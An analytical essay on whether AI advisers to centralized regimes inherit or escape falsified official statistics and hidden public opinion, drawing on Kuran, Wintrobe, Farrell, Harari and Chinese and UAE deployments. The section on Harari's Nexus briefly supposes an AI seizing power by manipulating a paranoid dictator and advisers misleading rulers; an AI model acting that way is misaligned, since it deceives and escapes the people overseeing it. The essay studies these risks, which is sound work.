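# Do AI advisers to centralized regimes inherit the distortions of falsified reporting?

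## Falsified reports, hidden opinions and what an AI adviser is

A centralized regime is a state in which a ruler or small leadership makes the decisions, appoints the people who report to it, and faces little challenge from an independent press, courts or opposition. Officials in such a state misreport results to the leadership, and citizens praise policies they privately dislike. Since 2025, some of these governments have also begun to consult AI systems. An AI adviser is any model whose forecasts, rankings or recommendations inform decisions at the top of a state, from a regression on ministry data (a formula fitted to past figures) to a large language model. Much of its information comes from the same officials and citizens, so it may inherit or amplify their falsehoods, though it may also escape them.

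An adviser escapes the distortion if its estimate is clearly closer to the true value than the report is, inherits it if both are about equally far off, and amplifies it if its estimate is further off. If an economy grew by 2 percent in a year and the ministry reported 2.7 percent, an adviser's estimate of 2.1 percent would escape most of the error, 2.7 would inherit it and 3.5 would amplify it. Reporting 2 percent growth as 2.7 matches the average overstatement that the economist Luis Martinez estimates for autocracies, according to the Becker Friedman Institute at the University of Chicago.

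The same AI adviser can do well on one question and badly on another when its data is falsified. If every province overstates its growth by the same proportion, each figure is wrong but the ranking is right, so an adviser choosing the slowest-growing province for extra money will choose correctly. If some provinces exaggerate more than others, the ranking can be wrong too. Honest mistakes in weighing or copying matter less because some are too high and others too low, so they mostly cancel out when a ministry averages thousands of reports. Averaging doesn't remove reporting bias, the systematic gap between reported and true values.

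### Opinions that citizens hide

In the 1995 book *Private Truths, Public Lies*, the economist Timur Kuran named the citizens' part of the problem "preference falsification". Econlib's *The Prevalence of Preference Falsification* quotes the book's definition, "the selection of a public preference that differs from one's private preference". A private preference is what a person would express without social pressure, and a public preference is what the person actually conveys to others. The Hindu quotes another of Kuran's wordings, which includes the phrase "perceived social pressures". Because the pressure need only be perceived, a citizen who wrongly suspects a neighbour of informing will be as careful as one who suspects correctly.

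The pressure to hide opinions doesn't have to come from a state. Econlib reports confidential interviews in which researchers asked 1,452 students at Northwestern University and the University of Michigan whether they had ever pretended to hold more progressive views than they did, to succeed socially or academically. Some 88 percent said yes, though people who misstate their views may misstate this too, and a single instance was enough for a yes. In a centralized regime, the police, employers and party offices can add penalties, and citizens have less reason to trust that a ballot or a pollster's questionnaire is secret.

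*Is There Really a Dictator's Dilemma?* (Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues, 2024) opens with the best-known case, that of Romania's communist leader, Nicolae Ceauşescu. In August 1968, a crowd in Bucharest cheered him when he denounced the invasion of Czechoslovakia. In late 1989, party officials hastily convened another crowd in the same square to hear him condemn unrest in the city of Timişoara, and this crowd jeered. Video of the event shows his shock, and within four days he and his wife were dead. Kuran argues that the revolutions of that year surprised nearly everyone, including participants, because the preferences people expressed in public differed from their private ones. A model trained on records of Ceauşescu's earlier rallies would have relied on the same applause he did.

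### The dictator's dilemma

Wintrobe (1998) wrote in *The Dictator's Dilemma* that a dictator cannot use force or money to find out whether the population genuinely worships him or does so on command. The chapter's example is the Roman emperor Nero, who was proud of his lyre playing. Greek cities began sending him every available prize for it, he rewarded their delegates with the first audience of the day, and he came to believe that only the Greeks really listened to music.

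The argument is that the more a ruler's opponents fear his threats, the more they avoid saying anything that might displease him, so they pose as supporters. The ruler then cannot tell how much support he has, which gives him more reason to feel insecure. If he responds with more repression, his information gets even worse.

Gehlbach and colleagues turned this into a small mathematical model. The ruler is either popular or unpopular, and neither he nor the opposition knows which. Both start from the same probability *p* that he is popular, and both then observe a public signal, such as the behaviour of a crowd. A popular ruler always gets cheers. An unpopular ruler gets them with probability *q*, which rises with repression: citizens weigh the discomfort of lying against the punishment for honesty, and as the punishment grows, more of them lie. After cheers, the probability that the ruler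 is popular is

*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*q*).

Suppose *p* is 40 percent. Cheers raise it to 87 percent if *q* is 0.1, to 57 percent if *q* is 0.5, and only to 43 percent if *q* is 0.9. If everyone cheers regardless, the ruler learns nothing from the cheers. Jeers are always sincere in this model, but a very repressive ruler rarely hears them.

The ruler must next decide whether to mobilize his security forces. Mobilizing keeps him in power but costs money, which is wasted if he was popular all along. Holding back costs nothing, but he falls if he is unpopular and the opposition challenges him. When repression is mild, the opposition believes the cheers and does not challenge him, so he has no dilemma. When repression is very heavy, nobody trusts the cheers and he always mobilizes, which is cheap because the forces are already on the payroll. At moderate levels, if he was unlikely to be popular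 in the first place, he gambles that the cheers are real, a gamble Ceauşescu lost, while the opposition gambles that they are false.

This qualifies Wintrobe's conclusion that greater power gives a dictator more reason to be afraid. Repression destroys information, but it also makes mobilizing easier, and the second effect can outweigh the first.

A simple extension of the model gives an idea of what accurate advice would be worth. Undisturbed rule has a value of 1, and rule that the ruler keeps by mobilizing has a value of 1 minus the cost of mobilizing. If an AI adviser revealed his true popularity to him alone, and the cost of a challenge is low enough for the opposition to consider one, he can expect 1 if he is popular and the lower value if he is not. When cheers leave a 57 percent chance that he is popular and mobilizing costs 0.5, the adviser raises his expected value from 0.57, the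 best he can do alone, to 0.79. In the more repressive case, with a 43 percent chance and a mobilizing cost of 0.1, the adviser raises it only from 0.90 to 0.94. A moderately repressive ruler therefore has much to gain from learning his true popularity, while a very repressive one does nearly as well by mobilizing regardless.

Rulers can also try to buy support. *How to understand, and deal with dictatorship* (Wintrobe, 2001) argues that repression alone does not keep a regime in place, and that successful dictators rule with the loyal support of at least some groups. Caplan (1999), reviewing an earlier book by Wintrobe, explains that the dictator pays supporters more than they could earn elsewhere, as some firms do with staff, and can withdraw the premium from anyone who proves disloyal. This threat is stronger than in a private firm because people have fewer opportunities outside the government-controlled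 system.

Payment of this kind secures obedience but does little to inform the ruler, because an official on a large premium has a lot to lose by bringing bad news. The official may also not be very good at the job. Sonin (2026), surveying research on nondemocratic politics, reports that these regimes commonly hire loyalists for posts that require competence and limit media freedom in ways that make the bureaucracy less efficient.

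### Reports that officials falsify

Economists call the relation between a ruler and such an official a principal-agent problem, in which a superior (the principal) has difficulty getting honest work or reports from a subordinate (the agent) who knows more and wants something else. A minister wants a good harvest and a truthful account of it, but the county head who knows what the harvest was and writes the account wants promotion. If promotion depends on the reported figure, he can get it by producing more grain or, with much less work, by writing down a larger number.

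Whether a county official pads a figure depends on what he stands to gain (G), the chance that someone finds out (d) and the penalty if they do (P). Padding benefits him when G is greater than d × P. Journalists, courts and opposition parties raise d. Where they are weak, he has only his superiors to worry about, and they may not look hard because the county's good figure improves their own. Officials can also be punished for honest reporting. The Becker Friedman Institute cites the Soviet census of 1937, after which the state executed the civil servants in charge because the findings were unsatisfactory.

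Officials inflate some figures and understate others. A village that must hand over a share of its harvest has a reason to report less grain than it has, and so does a county that hopes for relief funds. The central government therefore cannot correct the figures by reducing them all by a standard percentage.

The table shows one figure as it is reported from a village up to the capital. In this example, the numbers are invented, and each level of government answers to the one above it for meeting a target. The village has harvested 1,000 tonnes of grain.

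| Where the figure is | How it can change | Tonnes passed on |
|---|---|---|
| Field | The surveyor weighs a sample from the best plot and multiplies by the total area | 1,030 |
| Village office | The village head rounds up to the quota | 1,060 |
| Township | Clerks revise the villages' returns upwards before adding them together | 1,102 |
| County | Officials send low returns back for "rechecking" | 1,135 |
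| Province | Statisticians alter a definition, for example by counting damp grain as dry | 1,158 |
| National statistics office | Staff adjust the series, or hold back publication | 1,158 |
| Ruler's private office | Aides choose which figures and comparisons go into the briefing | 1,158, or nothing |

No step adds more than 4 percent, but the final figure is almost 16 percent too high. This can happen without anyone knowing the size of the total error, and the provincial statisticians may believe that they started from a sound number. The figure of 1,000 tonnes may exist only in a village notebook, if anyone wrote it down.

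Public opinion is reported through the same channels. When a county government surveys residents about how satisfied they are with it, they have a reason to give flattering answers, and the officials who compile those answers have a reason to inflate the results.

### Where a model enters

A government can connect a model to this chain at several points, and falsehoods enter differently at each. The *Guidelines for the Deployment and Application of Artificial Intelligence Large Models* (2025), which China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, issued jointly with the state planning commission, help show what this means in practice.

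**Training data.** Suppose a ministry trains a model to predict harvests from rainfall and fertilizer use, using the past harvest figures that reached the capital. The model will then predict what the province will report, which in the example above is 1,158 tonnes rather than the actual 1,000. It will still score well if the ministry tests it against other official figures with the same padding. Under the Chinese guidelines, departments should record the source, type and amount of the data they use, so that it is reliable and traceable. Such a record identifies the office that supplied a figure, but doesn't show whether the figure matches the actual harvest.

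A model with sound training data still goes wrong if someone gives it false current figures. That risk depends heavily on the task. For disaster warnings, the guidelines propose data from satellites, ground sensors and geological monitoring stations. For assessing whether a policy has worked, they propose public feedback, market reactions, economic indicators and public satisfaction. Policy assessment is more exposed to falsification because public feedback and economic indicators come largely from people who have something to fear or gain from the answer, an incentive that sensors lack.

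**Tuning by the owner.** The organisation that runs a model can change its behaviour after the initial training. The guidelines require mechanisms for deciding which queries a model should answer or refuse, filters for "sensitive content", and a review of training data that draws on the news media's experience of content review. They also call for user feedback to improve the model, which gives officials a way to object to answers they dislike. Ownership also matters for narrower systems, such as automated auditing. Cowhig (2026), in *AI Enlisted in PRC Efforts at Anti-Corruption*, observes that such auditing in China can favour centralization, but that how it works always depends on who controls the data sets and who sets the criteria for anomalous behaviour.

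In the last step, the ruler decides how to use the AI's advice. Erskine and Miller (2026), in *Computer says, "war"*, distinguish automated systems, which act on their own calculations, from decision-support systems, which supply predictions or recommendations while people keep the final decision. AI advisers are decision-support systems. Erskine and Miller warn of automation bias, the human tendency to trust and follow computer output, and argue that fluent language models make it worse because users credit them with judgement. A ruler who discounts a minister's optimistic assessment may accept the same assessment from a machine. He may also ignore accurate output that he does not like.

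Lower-level officials can use models too. The guidelines encourage staff to draft documents with them, and under the guidelines county and lower-level governments should, in principle, use the models of the government above them. A county official could then draft a report with the same system that a superior uses to read it. That would save them both time, but the system would add no independent information about the harvest.

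### What governments used in 2025 and 2026

The United Arab Emirates, a federation of seven monarchies, has the most ambitious public plan. In 2025 its prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, announced that from January 2026 a National Artificial Intelligence System would be an advisory member of the cabinet, the Ministerial Development Council and the boards of all federal entities and government companies. The system's purpose, according to the Dubai Media Office's announcement, *Mohammed bin Rashid announces changes in the UAE Government*, is to support decision-making and analyse decisions in real time.

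On 2 September 2026 the cabinet approved another system, the Cabinet AI Adviser. It has 32 specialised assistants to analyse policies, legislation and strategies, assess their likely impact, review practice abroad, make recommendations and follow up on how ministers carry out decisions, according to Al Amir's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils AI Cabinet adviser as new government season begins* (2026). MENA Startup Digest's *UAE Cabinet Launches AI Advisor System With 32 Specialised Agents* reported that the cabinet also approved a framework for issuing its decisions with AI support.

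These descriptions say what the system is for, but there is much less evidence that it has changed a decision. The closest evidence comes from the emirate of Abu Dhabi, whose Executive Council held its first meeting with an AI platform in September 2026. The National's *Sheikh Khaled chairs first Abu Dhabi Executive Council meeting* (2026) reports that AI tools "shaped discussion on key public programmes". The council approved the expansion of a liveability strategy and a nurseries project, but the tools could have shaped the discussion without changing its outcome. A federal law now also limits AI's formal role by requiring human review of AI-generated decisions and recommendations and barring AI systems from taking over the decision-making powers of government authorities, according to The National's *UAE issues new rules for AI use in federal government* (2026).

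In China, adoption began at lower levels of government. In February 2025, weeks after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 language model, local leaders began telling officials to use it. The Star's *Local officials in China told to use DeepSeek AI* (2025) reported that officials in Laibin, in the southern region of Guangxi, were told to apply AI to "decision-making, analysis and problem-solving", and that a training manual elsewhere described AI as a potential "adviser and assistant" to a municipal party committee. The party secretary of Zhengzhou wanted all the city's officials to master such models, according to China Daily.

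Actual use was more modest. *PRC Deploys DeepSeek Across Local Governments* (Thome, 2025) cites the Chinese think tank Zhiding, which counted 72 provincial and city governments that had fully deployed DeepSeek by early March 2025. Most of the applications Thome describes were services for the public and businesses. Guiyang had a chatbot, a telephone hotline and an emergency dispatch system, and Beijing had a tool to help companies register and file forms. The central government had not said whether it would adopt the model.

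Lists of planned uses are even weaker evidence of influence. Xiamen City Data Administration's *List of Artificial Intelligence Application Scenario Opportunities*, from March 2025, contains 110 uses that city and district departments wanted, with contact details for companies that might supply them. The national guidelines that followed in October suggest using models for policy assessment, emergency response and market risk prediction, among other applications, but restrict them to a "supportive" role.

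One Chinese case does connect a model's output to a decision. In Hefei, the capital of Anhui province, a language model evaluated a tender for elevators in 15 minutes, a task that would normally take five experts three and a half hours. A human panel reviewed the model's findings and unanimously approved them, according to *AI sparks regulatory revolution in bidding in east China province* (2026), a Xinhua report on People's Daily Online. The decision was small and far from the top of the state, and the account comes from state media. Because the panel had seen the model's findings, its approval does not show whether the experts would have reached the same result on their own.

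## The view that AI inherits the falsehoods and makes them worse

The most pessimistic account of what AI does with false reports began as a blog essay, *Seeing Like a Finite State Machine*, by the political scientist Henry Farrell in November 2019. Farrell suggested that machine learning (software that finds patterns in past data and uses them to make predictions) might make authoritarian governments' decisions worse, though he called this "no more than a plausible conjecture". He was disputing a view then spreading in Washington that China would use machine learning and mass surveillance to overcome the difficulty authoritarian governments have always had in gathering information.

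Farrell developed the idea with two other political scientists in *Spirals of Delusion* (Farrell, Newman and Wallace, 2022), an article in the magazine Foreign Affairs. It argues that AI can undermine an autocracy by reflecting its leaders' beliefs back at them. The leaders then grow surer that citizens accept a policy, and learn otherwise only when it is too late. Farrell wanted to answer the historian Yuval Harari, who had argued in 2018 that AI could turn the concentration of information from a handicap of authoritarian regimes into an advantage. In *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain’t what it’s cracked up to be*, Farrell (2023) wrote that the article's "boldly stated arguments are better described as plausibility claims". The 2022 article explains how an AI adviser could make a regime's errors worse, but it doesn't measure how often this has happened.

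### From a false report to a trusted forecast

The argument starts with the figures that decide officials' careers. In China, local officials could win promotion if their region's economy grew fast, so they often manipulated the growth statistics or pursued policies that raised output in the short term and left the problems to their successors.

Better reporting technology doesn't remove the incentive to misreport. After the SARS epidemic of 2003, China built an internet-based system for reporting infectious diseases. Farrell and colleagues recount that when Covid-19 appeared in Wuhan in late 2019, the local authorities did not use the system. They punished a doctor who had raised the alarm, and kept announcing that there were no new cases until important local political meetings were over. An AI model that searched the system for outbreaks would not have found this one.

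Officials can also put false data into an automated system. During the pandemic, Chinese authorities gave people a green, yellow or red health code, which determined whether they could travel. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (Anastasopoulos and Lian, 2026) describes how a corruption scandal caused a run on rural banks in Henan province in 2022. Local officials reportedly turned depositors' codes red to stop them from travelling to a protest. A model that used the codes to track the epidemic would have counted those depositors as infection risks.

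A model reproduces whatever is in the records it learns from. Amazon once trained a recruitment model on résumés that human recruiters had assessed, and the model discriminated against women because the recruiters had. A model trained on padded harvest figures likewise reproduces the padding.

Automation bias, the habit of trusting computer output, can make an inherited error worse. Farrell and colleagues quote the technologist Maciej Ceglowski, who called machine learning "money laundering for bias". A prejudice or a false figure goes in, and the output looks like the neutral result of a calculation. Anastasopoulos and Lian warn that automation can make bad data look "hard" and "authoritative", and that the companies selling the software may overstate its reliability.

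Some evidence points against this view. Anastasopoulos and Lian cite research on "algorithm aversion" suggesting that people who see an algorithm make mistakes can become less willing to rely on it. A ruler who saw his AI adviser make a few bad errors might therefore start to ignore it. But he has to learn of the errors first, and few people in a centralized regime will want to tell him.

Democracies have biased models too, but people harmed by them can complain. If a hiring algorithm rejects applicants from one ethnic group, they can protest, sue or go to a newspaper. In his 2019 essay, Farrell concedes that it is harder to mobilize against an algorithm than against open discrimination, but argues that authoritarian societies have much weaker means of correction, and in extreme cases almost none. The leader's ideology also affects what the software is used for and how officials interpret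 its results. If those results reflect a prejudice the officials already hold, nobody inside the system has a reason to notice it.

One of the article's own cases, China's campaign against rural poverty, complicates this. Xi Jinping had presented the campaign as a victory for big data and AI, but he later acknowledged flaws in it, including cases in which officials had pushed people out of their rural homes and into urban apartments to improve the statistics. As some of them fell back into poverty, he questioned whether uniform numerical targets were the right approach. A centralized regime can therefore discover and admit an error without a free press, at least after the damage is done. Data technology failed to prevent the deception, but neither this case nor Wuhan is an example of a model making a false figure worse.

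### How an error feeds on itself

To explain why errors would grow, Farrell and colleagues use predictive policing, in which software uses past crime records to decide where to send patrols. More patrols in a district lead to more arrests there, so the software recommends still more patrols.

In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017) modeled such loops mathematically. In their simplest case, one police officer covers two districts. Each day the software randomly picks which one the officer visits, with odds proportional to the number of crimes on record in each. If the officer finds a crime, it goes on the record, which slightly raises the odds that the software will pick that district again. Nobody records crimes in the other district that day.

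Suppose a visit to A uncovers a crime 10 percent of the time and a visit to B 11 percent of the time. If patrols matched the crime rates, B would get 52.4 percent of them. But Ensign and colleagues prove that the software will eventually send every patrol to B, because B's small lead brings it more patrols, which find more crimes, which increase its lead. If the two crime rates are equal, the division of patrols settles at a random level that depends on how many crimes were on record at the start, rather than at an even split.

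They also simulated drug crime in two districts of Oakland, California, using historical police records and estimates of actual drug use. The busier district should have received 56.7 percent of patrols, but the software again ended up sending all of them there.

Reports from residents weaken the loop, because residents can call the police from a district that no officer visits. Putting the crime rates of 10 and 11 percent into the paper's formula shows how much this matters:

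| Weight of residents' reports in the data | Share of patrols sent to B |
|---|---|
| Half | 53.6% |
| One tenth | 62.4% |
| None | 100% |
| Correct share | 52.4% |

This supports what Farrell and colleagues say about open criticism. When residents' reports make up half of the data, the result is nearly right, and it gets steadily less accurate as their share falls. The formula assumes that residents report crime honestly wherever they live. In a centralized regime they may be afraid to, which would weaken the correction further.

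Engineers can repair the loop by discarding some of the records. If officers spend 90 percent of their days in one district, the software should ignore 90 percent of the crimes they find there. In the simulations, this brought patrols back to roughly the correct shares. But the repair assumes that police and residents record crime at its true rate, and Ensign and colleagues warn that it might not work otherwise. It corrects for where the police looked but would not correct for crimes that a police chief invented or hid.

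The loop could be more dangerous in the search for dissidents. If the police train a model on arrest records, it will point them to the groups they already suspect, and each new arrest will seem to confirm the pattern. Anastasopoulos and Lian add that real opponents are so rare that even an accurate model mostly flags innocent people. In their example, a model that is 99 percent accurate scans a million people, ten of whom are real threats. It will probably find most of the ten, but it will also flag about 10,000 others. If the police arrested one in a hundred of those flagged and retrained the model on those arrests, nearly all the new "dissidents" in its training data would be innocent.

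### A worked example with growth targets

Targets can create a similar loop in economic statistics. Suppose an economy actually grows by 3 percent every year, but officials report 5 percent. The AI adviser learns only from the official figures, so it estimates growth at 5 percent. The central government wants improvement and sets the next target at 6 percent. Officials who miss the target will lose their chance of promotion, so they report 6 percent. The adviser takes in the new figure, and the cycle repeats the next year.

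| Round | Target | Reported growth | True growth | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | 5% | 3% | 2 |
| 1 | 6% | 6% | 3% | 3 |
| 2 | 7% | 7% | 3% | 4 |
| 3 | 8% | 8% | 3% | 5 |

Over these four years, the economy grows by 13 percent, but its reported growth is 29 percent. In any single year, the adviser's estimate is exactly as wrong as the official report, so it only inherits the error. The error grows each year because the government bases each new target on the last estimate.

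Without any AI, a planner could make the same mistake by taking the 5 percent at face value and adding a point. But an experienced planner who suspects padding might first take a point off, which would leave the target at 5 percent and the gap at 2 points. In this example, the gap widens each year by the increase the government wants minus the discount it applies for padding. How much AI amplifies falsehoods therefore depends on how much of the planner's suspicion it replaces. It makes things worse if the planner drops the discount because an apparently neutral model has confirmed the reported figure, but it changes nothing if the planner never doubted the reports.

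The gap can also stop growing without closing. Officials may decide that nobody will believe a figure above 8 percent, in which case the gap stays at 5 points.

An outside check does more. Suppose the government bases its target on a separate estimate from satellite images, which puts growth at 3.5 percent. It sets a target of 4.5 percent, officials report 4.5 percent, and the gap falls to 1.5 points. The gap stays there because next year's satellite estimate will not depend on this year's reports. The government could also stop using reported growth to decide promotions, which would remove much of the reason to lie.

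### Censorship and data from other countries

Officials put false information on the record when they pad growth figures, but information also goes missing when citizens keep quiet or censors delete complaints. In *The Authoritarian Data Problem*, the political scientists Eddie Yang and Margaret Roberts (2023) argue that censorship and propaganda make a country's data more uniform, which affects the AI systems trained on it. A model needs examples of both anger and approval to tell them apart. If almost all its training text about a policy is favourable, it will have difficulty recognising opposition. Yang argues in *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control* that more repression means less information.

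The gap matters most in a crisis. In an interview for Truex's *Will AI Create Permanent Dictatorships?* (2026), Roberts said that people may suddenly say things they had long kept to themselves, and a model trained on their earlier, more cautious statements will have few examples of such language.

In *Censorship of Online Encyclopedias*, Yang and Roberts (2021) provide direct evidence that censored text changes what a model learns. They compared language software trained on Chinese Wikipedia with software trained on Baidu Baike, a Chinese encyclopedia that reviews every edit before publication. The two produced different associations for words such as "democracy", and this affected how models classified news headlines as positive or negative. Baidu Baike is also much larger, with more than 27 million entries compared with 1.3 million for Chinese Wikipedia, according to Yang (2024) in *Authoritarianism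 Could Poison AI*.

Yang and Roberts also point out that data cross borders in both directions, so text that one government has censored or written can reach AI developers in other countries. Yang reports that ChatGPT praised Mao Zedong more in Chinese than in English when asked why he was a great leader. A later study in Nature, which its authors summarise in Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, found that governments that control their media may also end up shaping the training data of American models.

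However, authoritarian governments can get material from free countries that their own citizens are afraid to write. Farrell describes an experiment in which Yang improved a Chinese censorship model by adding posts from Twitter. Such material is an imperfect substitute, since people abroad don't say exactly what Chinese citizens would say if they were free to. But it means that even a regime that censors heavily doesn't have to rely entirely on what its own citizens dare to write.

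*Spirals of Delusion* (2022) is mainly about models that a state trains on its own data, and discusses large language models only as a tool for producing disinformation. Today's language models are trained on text from across the world. A model whose training data include foreign economists' doubts about a country's statistics could flag reported growth of 8 percent as suspiciously high, if its operator allows it to. It would help much less with a single county's harvest, because the only figures may come from the officials who falsified them.

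## The view that AI lets rulers bypass the people who falsify

*Why Technology Favors Tyranny* (Harari, 2018), the essay that Farrell set out to answer, argues that AI could strengthen centralized regimes. Harari describes democracy and dictatorship as two ways of processing data. A democracy spreads information and decisions among many people and institutions, while a dictatorship concentrates both in one place. In the twentieth century that concentration was a handicap, because nobody at the centre could process all the information fast enough to make good decisions. Harari gives this as one reason the Soviet economy lagged far behind the American one.

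AI can process far more information than a planning office, and machine learning works better with more data. Harari argues that a government that ignores privacy and puts everything about a billion people into one database will get much better algorithms than one with partial records on a million. If such a government ordered all its citizens to have their DNA sequenced and to share their medical data, it would gain an immense advantage in medical research. He therefore thinks that centralizing information, once a handicap, could become an advantage.

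This argument is about how much information a government can handle, but more information doesn't remove reporting bias. If reports are 5 percent too high on average, a billion of them are as biased as a million. DNA suits Harari's case because people can't easily falsify it and have little reason to try, but censored text is different. According to Farrell, Yang's experiment found that giving a censorship model more censored Chinese posts instead of Twitter posts barely improved it.

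However, greater processing capacity could reduce falsification indirectly. A central government relies on townships, counties and provinces to add up and summarise village reports partly because it can't read them all itself, and each of those offices can alter the figures. In the earlier grain example, sending the surveyor's figure straight to a central computer would have cut the error from almost 16 percent to 3 percent. The village head might then put more pressure on the surveyor, because the surveyor's figure would be the only one left to change.

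### How Harari qualified the argument in *Nexus*

By the time he published the book *Nexus* in 2024, Harari was more cautious. In *AI Will Take Over Human Systems From Within*, an interview from shortly before that year's US election, he calls the idea that AI favours dictatorships "one prominent hypothesis". In another interview about the book, SpotMedia's *AI is not all good news for dictators*, he still says that replacing apparatchiks (party officials) with AI might make Soviet-style networks superior. But he now gives more weight to the mistakes an AI can make and to the difficulty of controlling it.

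Like Farrell and his colleagues, Harari now stresses that a dictatorship lacks ways to correct an AI's mistakes. The 2018 essay already described a small mistake of this kind, from October 2017, when Facebook's software mistranslated a Palestinian labourer's "Good morning" as "Hurt them" and Israeli security forces arrested him. They released him when they realised the mistake. A wrong forecast for a whole country would be harder to spot, because the police couldn't resolve it by questioning one man. Harari also now rejects as naive the belief that more information brings more truth, since truthful accounts take time and money to produce and fictions take little of either. That weakens his earlier claim about the billion-person database, at least for data that people have a reason to falsify.

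He has nearly reversed his view on whether rulers can control AI. In 2018 he wrote that AI "will probably always obey its human masters". He now compares it to a subordinate who has grown too powerful. He notes that no democratic revolution ever toppled a Roman emperor, but generals, governors and relatives overthrew, killed or manipulated dozens. He argues that an AI trying to take power in the United States might have to overcome Congress, the courts, the states and the press, whereas in a dictatorship it would only have to manipulate one paranoid person. SuperSummary's *Nexus* quotes the book's description of dictators as "the weakest spot in humanity's anti-AI shield".

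A ruler could have a milder version of this problem even if the AI has no ambitions. He can compare the accounts of ten ministers, but if everything reaches him through one system, he depends on that system and on whoever runs it. Bypassing thousands of officials could remove many small distortions but also make a large one possible.

### Sensors instead of reports

An AI adviser can get around a dishonest official by using sensors instead of the official's reports, using records of what people do instead of what they say, or comparing the official's figures with those from other sources.

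A village head who falsifies his harvest report can't change a satellite image of the fields. Automatic air pollution monitors can likewise send readings directly to the capital, without a local clerk. AI is useful here because raw measurements take a lot of work to interpret. A satellite records the light that fields reflect, not tonnes of grain, and no ministry could employ enough people to study every field every week. A model can find the fields, identify the crop and estimate the yield.

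To do this, the model needs examples that match images to known harvests. If the ministry uses padded harvest reports for this, the model will reproduce the padding, and the satellite data will seem to confirm the officials' figures. If outside inspectors instead weigh the grain from a few hundred randomly chosen fields, the model can learn how images relate to actual harvests and apply that to millions of other fields. The government can then rely on far fewer honest people, though it still needs some.

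### Records of behaviour instead of opinions

During a food shortage, a citizen loses nothing by telling a pollster that she trusts the government to keep the shops full. But if she doesn't believe it, she will probably buy extra rice, because acting on the lie could leave her family hungry. Purchases, journeys and internet searches can therefore reveal beliefs that people hide. A model could compare rice sales with survey answers in every city and find where people claim confidence but stock up. It would still have to rule out other explanations for the extra sales, such as a coming holiday.

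Watching people used to require informers, who had their own reasons to lie. Harari told SpotMedia that the Securitate, Romania's secret police under Ceauşescu, had about 40,000 agents and 400,000 civilian informers at its height and still couldn't track everyone all the time. Phones, cameras and microphones could make this easier, and AI could analyse the data they collect. In her 2026 interview with Truex, Roberts said that AI might "reduce what we call the principal agent problem in surveillance", because a government could rely on a machine instead of people with different incentives. With a camera, there is no informer to invent a plot for a reward or keep quiet about a friend.

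In his 2018 essay, Harari imagines an extreme case in which North Koreans have to wear bracelets that monitor their blood pressure and brain activity. Anyone who showed signs of anger at a picture of Kim Jong Un could be in a prison camp the next day. People can control their words more easily than their blood pressure, which makes the idea frightening, but a loyal citizen who was merely nervous might also have high blood pressure.

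The model of the dictator's dilemma can illustrate how much behavioural data could help a ruler. In a very repressive state, an unpopular ruler might hear cheers 90 percent of the time, which leaves him a 10 percent chance of discovering that he is unpopular. Suppose he also sees shopping data, which always look calm if he is popular but only 30 percent of the time if he isn't. If the two signals are independent, an unpopular ruler gets both cheers and calm shopping data 27 percent of the time (0.9 × 0.3), so his chance of learning the truth rises from 10 to 73 percent.

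### Checking one record against another

Suppose a county head reports that factory output grew by 10 percent, but other agencies' records show that electricity use rose by 2 percent, rail freight rose by 1 percent and tax receipts didn't change. To make his figure believable, he would have to get all three agencies to alter their records. If he has an even chance of persuading each one, and their decisions are independent, his chance of persuading all three is one in eight. If the same superior controls all three agencies, he may need to persuade only that superior.

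Auditors made such comparisons long before AI, but software can check every county every month. This raises the chance of detection, *d* in the earlier formula, so padding is worthwhile in fewer cases. A mismatch doesn't show what the true figure is. The factories may have bought more efficient machines, and an investigator would have to visit to find out.

China has used this method against corruption. The South China Morning Post's *Is China’s corruption-busting AI system ‘Zero Trust’ being turned off* reported that an AI system operating in only 30 counties and cities had helped catch 8,721 officials. The system could draw on more than 150 government databases. It compared data on officials' work and personal lives, looking for signs such as an unusual rise in bank savings. The total doesn't show how many honest officials the system also flagged.

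In a more detailed case, AI flagged possible misconduct in the tenders for several public projects in Zhejiang province. Investigators detained Feng Jiang, an administrator of state-owned assets, in January 2025. They found that he had taken hundreds of thousands of yuan from bidders to pay off members of the committees reviewing the tenders, and a court later sentenced him to two and a half years in prison. According to The Standard's *China enlists AI to sniff out corruption in public bidding*, a local investigator said that his agency couldn't look at every project, but that big data gave it leads to follow. The story comes from the state broadcaster CCTV, which had good reason to choose a success. Both examples also concern hidden bribes, and the government can't learn how fast a province is growing by catching officials who take them.

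### Advice without fear or favour

Some Chinese researchers claim more broadly that a machine will give franker advice than a person. In July 2018, the South China Morning Post's *Artificial intelligence, immune to fear or favour* reported that China's foreign ministry was already using an early AI system built by the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Feng Shuai, a researcher at the Shanghai Institutes for International Studies, said such a system would be immune to passion, honour and fear, whereas people can never escape "the interference of hormones or glucose". It would also ignore moral considerations that conflicted with strategic goals. A month earlier, Xi Jinping had asked Chinese diplomats for "cool-headed analysis".

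Feng is right that software has no career to protect. An ambassador might leave out a prediction of a coup in a friendly country because he expects trouble for making it. But the system's inputs range from spy satellite images to cocktail-party gossip, and the diplomats who pass on the gossip have careers to protect. Researchers also acknowledged that an operator could change the results by altering some parameters. If the operator raised the threshold for warning of unrest from a 20 percent risk to 40 percent, the system would no longer warn about a country at 30 percent, even though fear had not affected the calculation.

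There is little public evidence of how well the system worked. A researcher at the academy told the newspaper that the system had vetted "nearly all foreign investment projects" in recent years, with "encouraging results", but the article gives no accuracy figures. She and others stressed that people would make the final decisions. The United Arab Emirates promotes its Cabinet AI Adviser on different grounds. The Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid chairs UAE Cabinet meeting* emphasises faster study of projects and better government output.

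An AI's lack of fear is also a disadvantage for the ruler. According to SuperSummary, Harari argues in *Nexus* that regimes struggle to control bots because fear and punishment don't work on them. A ruler can threaten a minister who misleads him, but if an AI adviser misleads him, he can threaten only the people who run it. Those people then have the same reasons to please him that ministers have.

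### What the bypass requires

This works only if the officials being monitored can't alter the data. A county head could tamper with a pollution monitor on a roof in his own county, though not with a satellite. Officials can also alter digital records. In Henan, officials reportedly turned bank depositors' health codes red, which changed data that the central government might have trusted.

The operators must also be independent of the people they measure. Officials resisted the anti-corruption system, and administrative barriers kept the foreign ministry from getting some of the data it needed from other agencies. Operators can also have their own biases. In the same interview as Roberts, the political scientist Jennifer Pan said that Chinese officials will tolerate many false alarms to avoid missing a real threat. An operator with that incentive would set the system to flag too many people,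 and the ruler would think the public was more hostile than it was.

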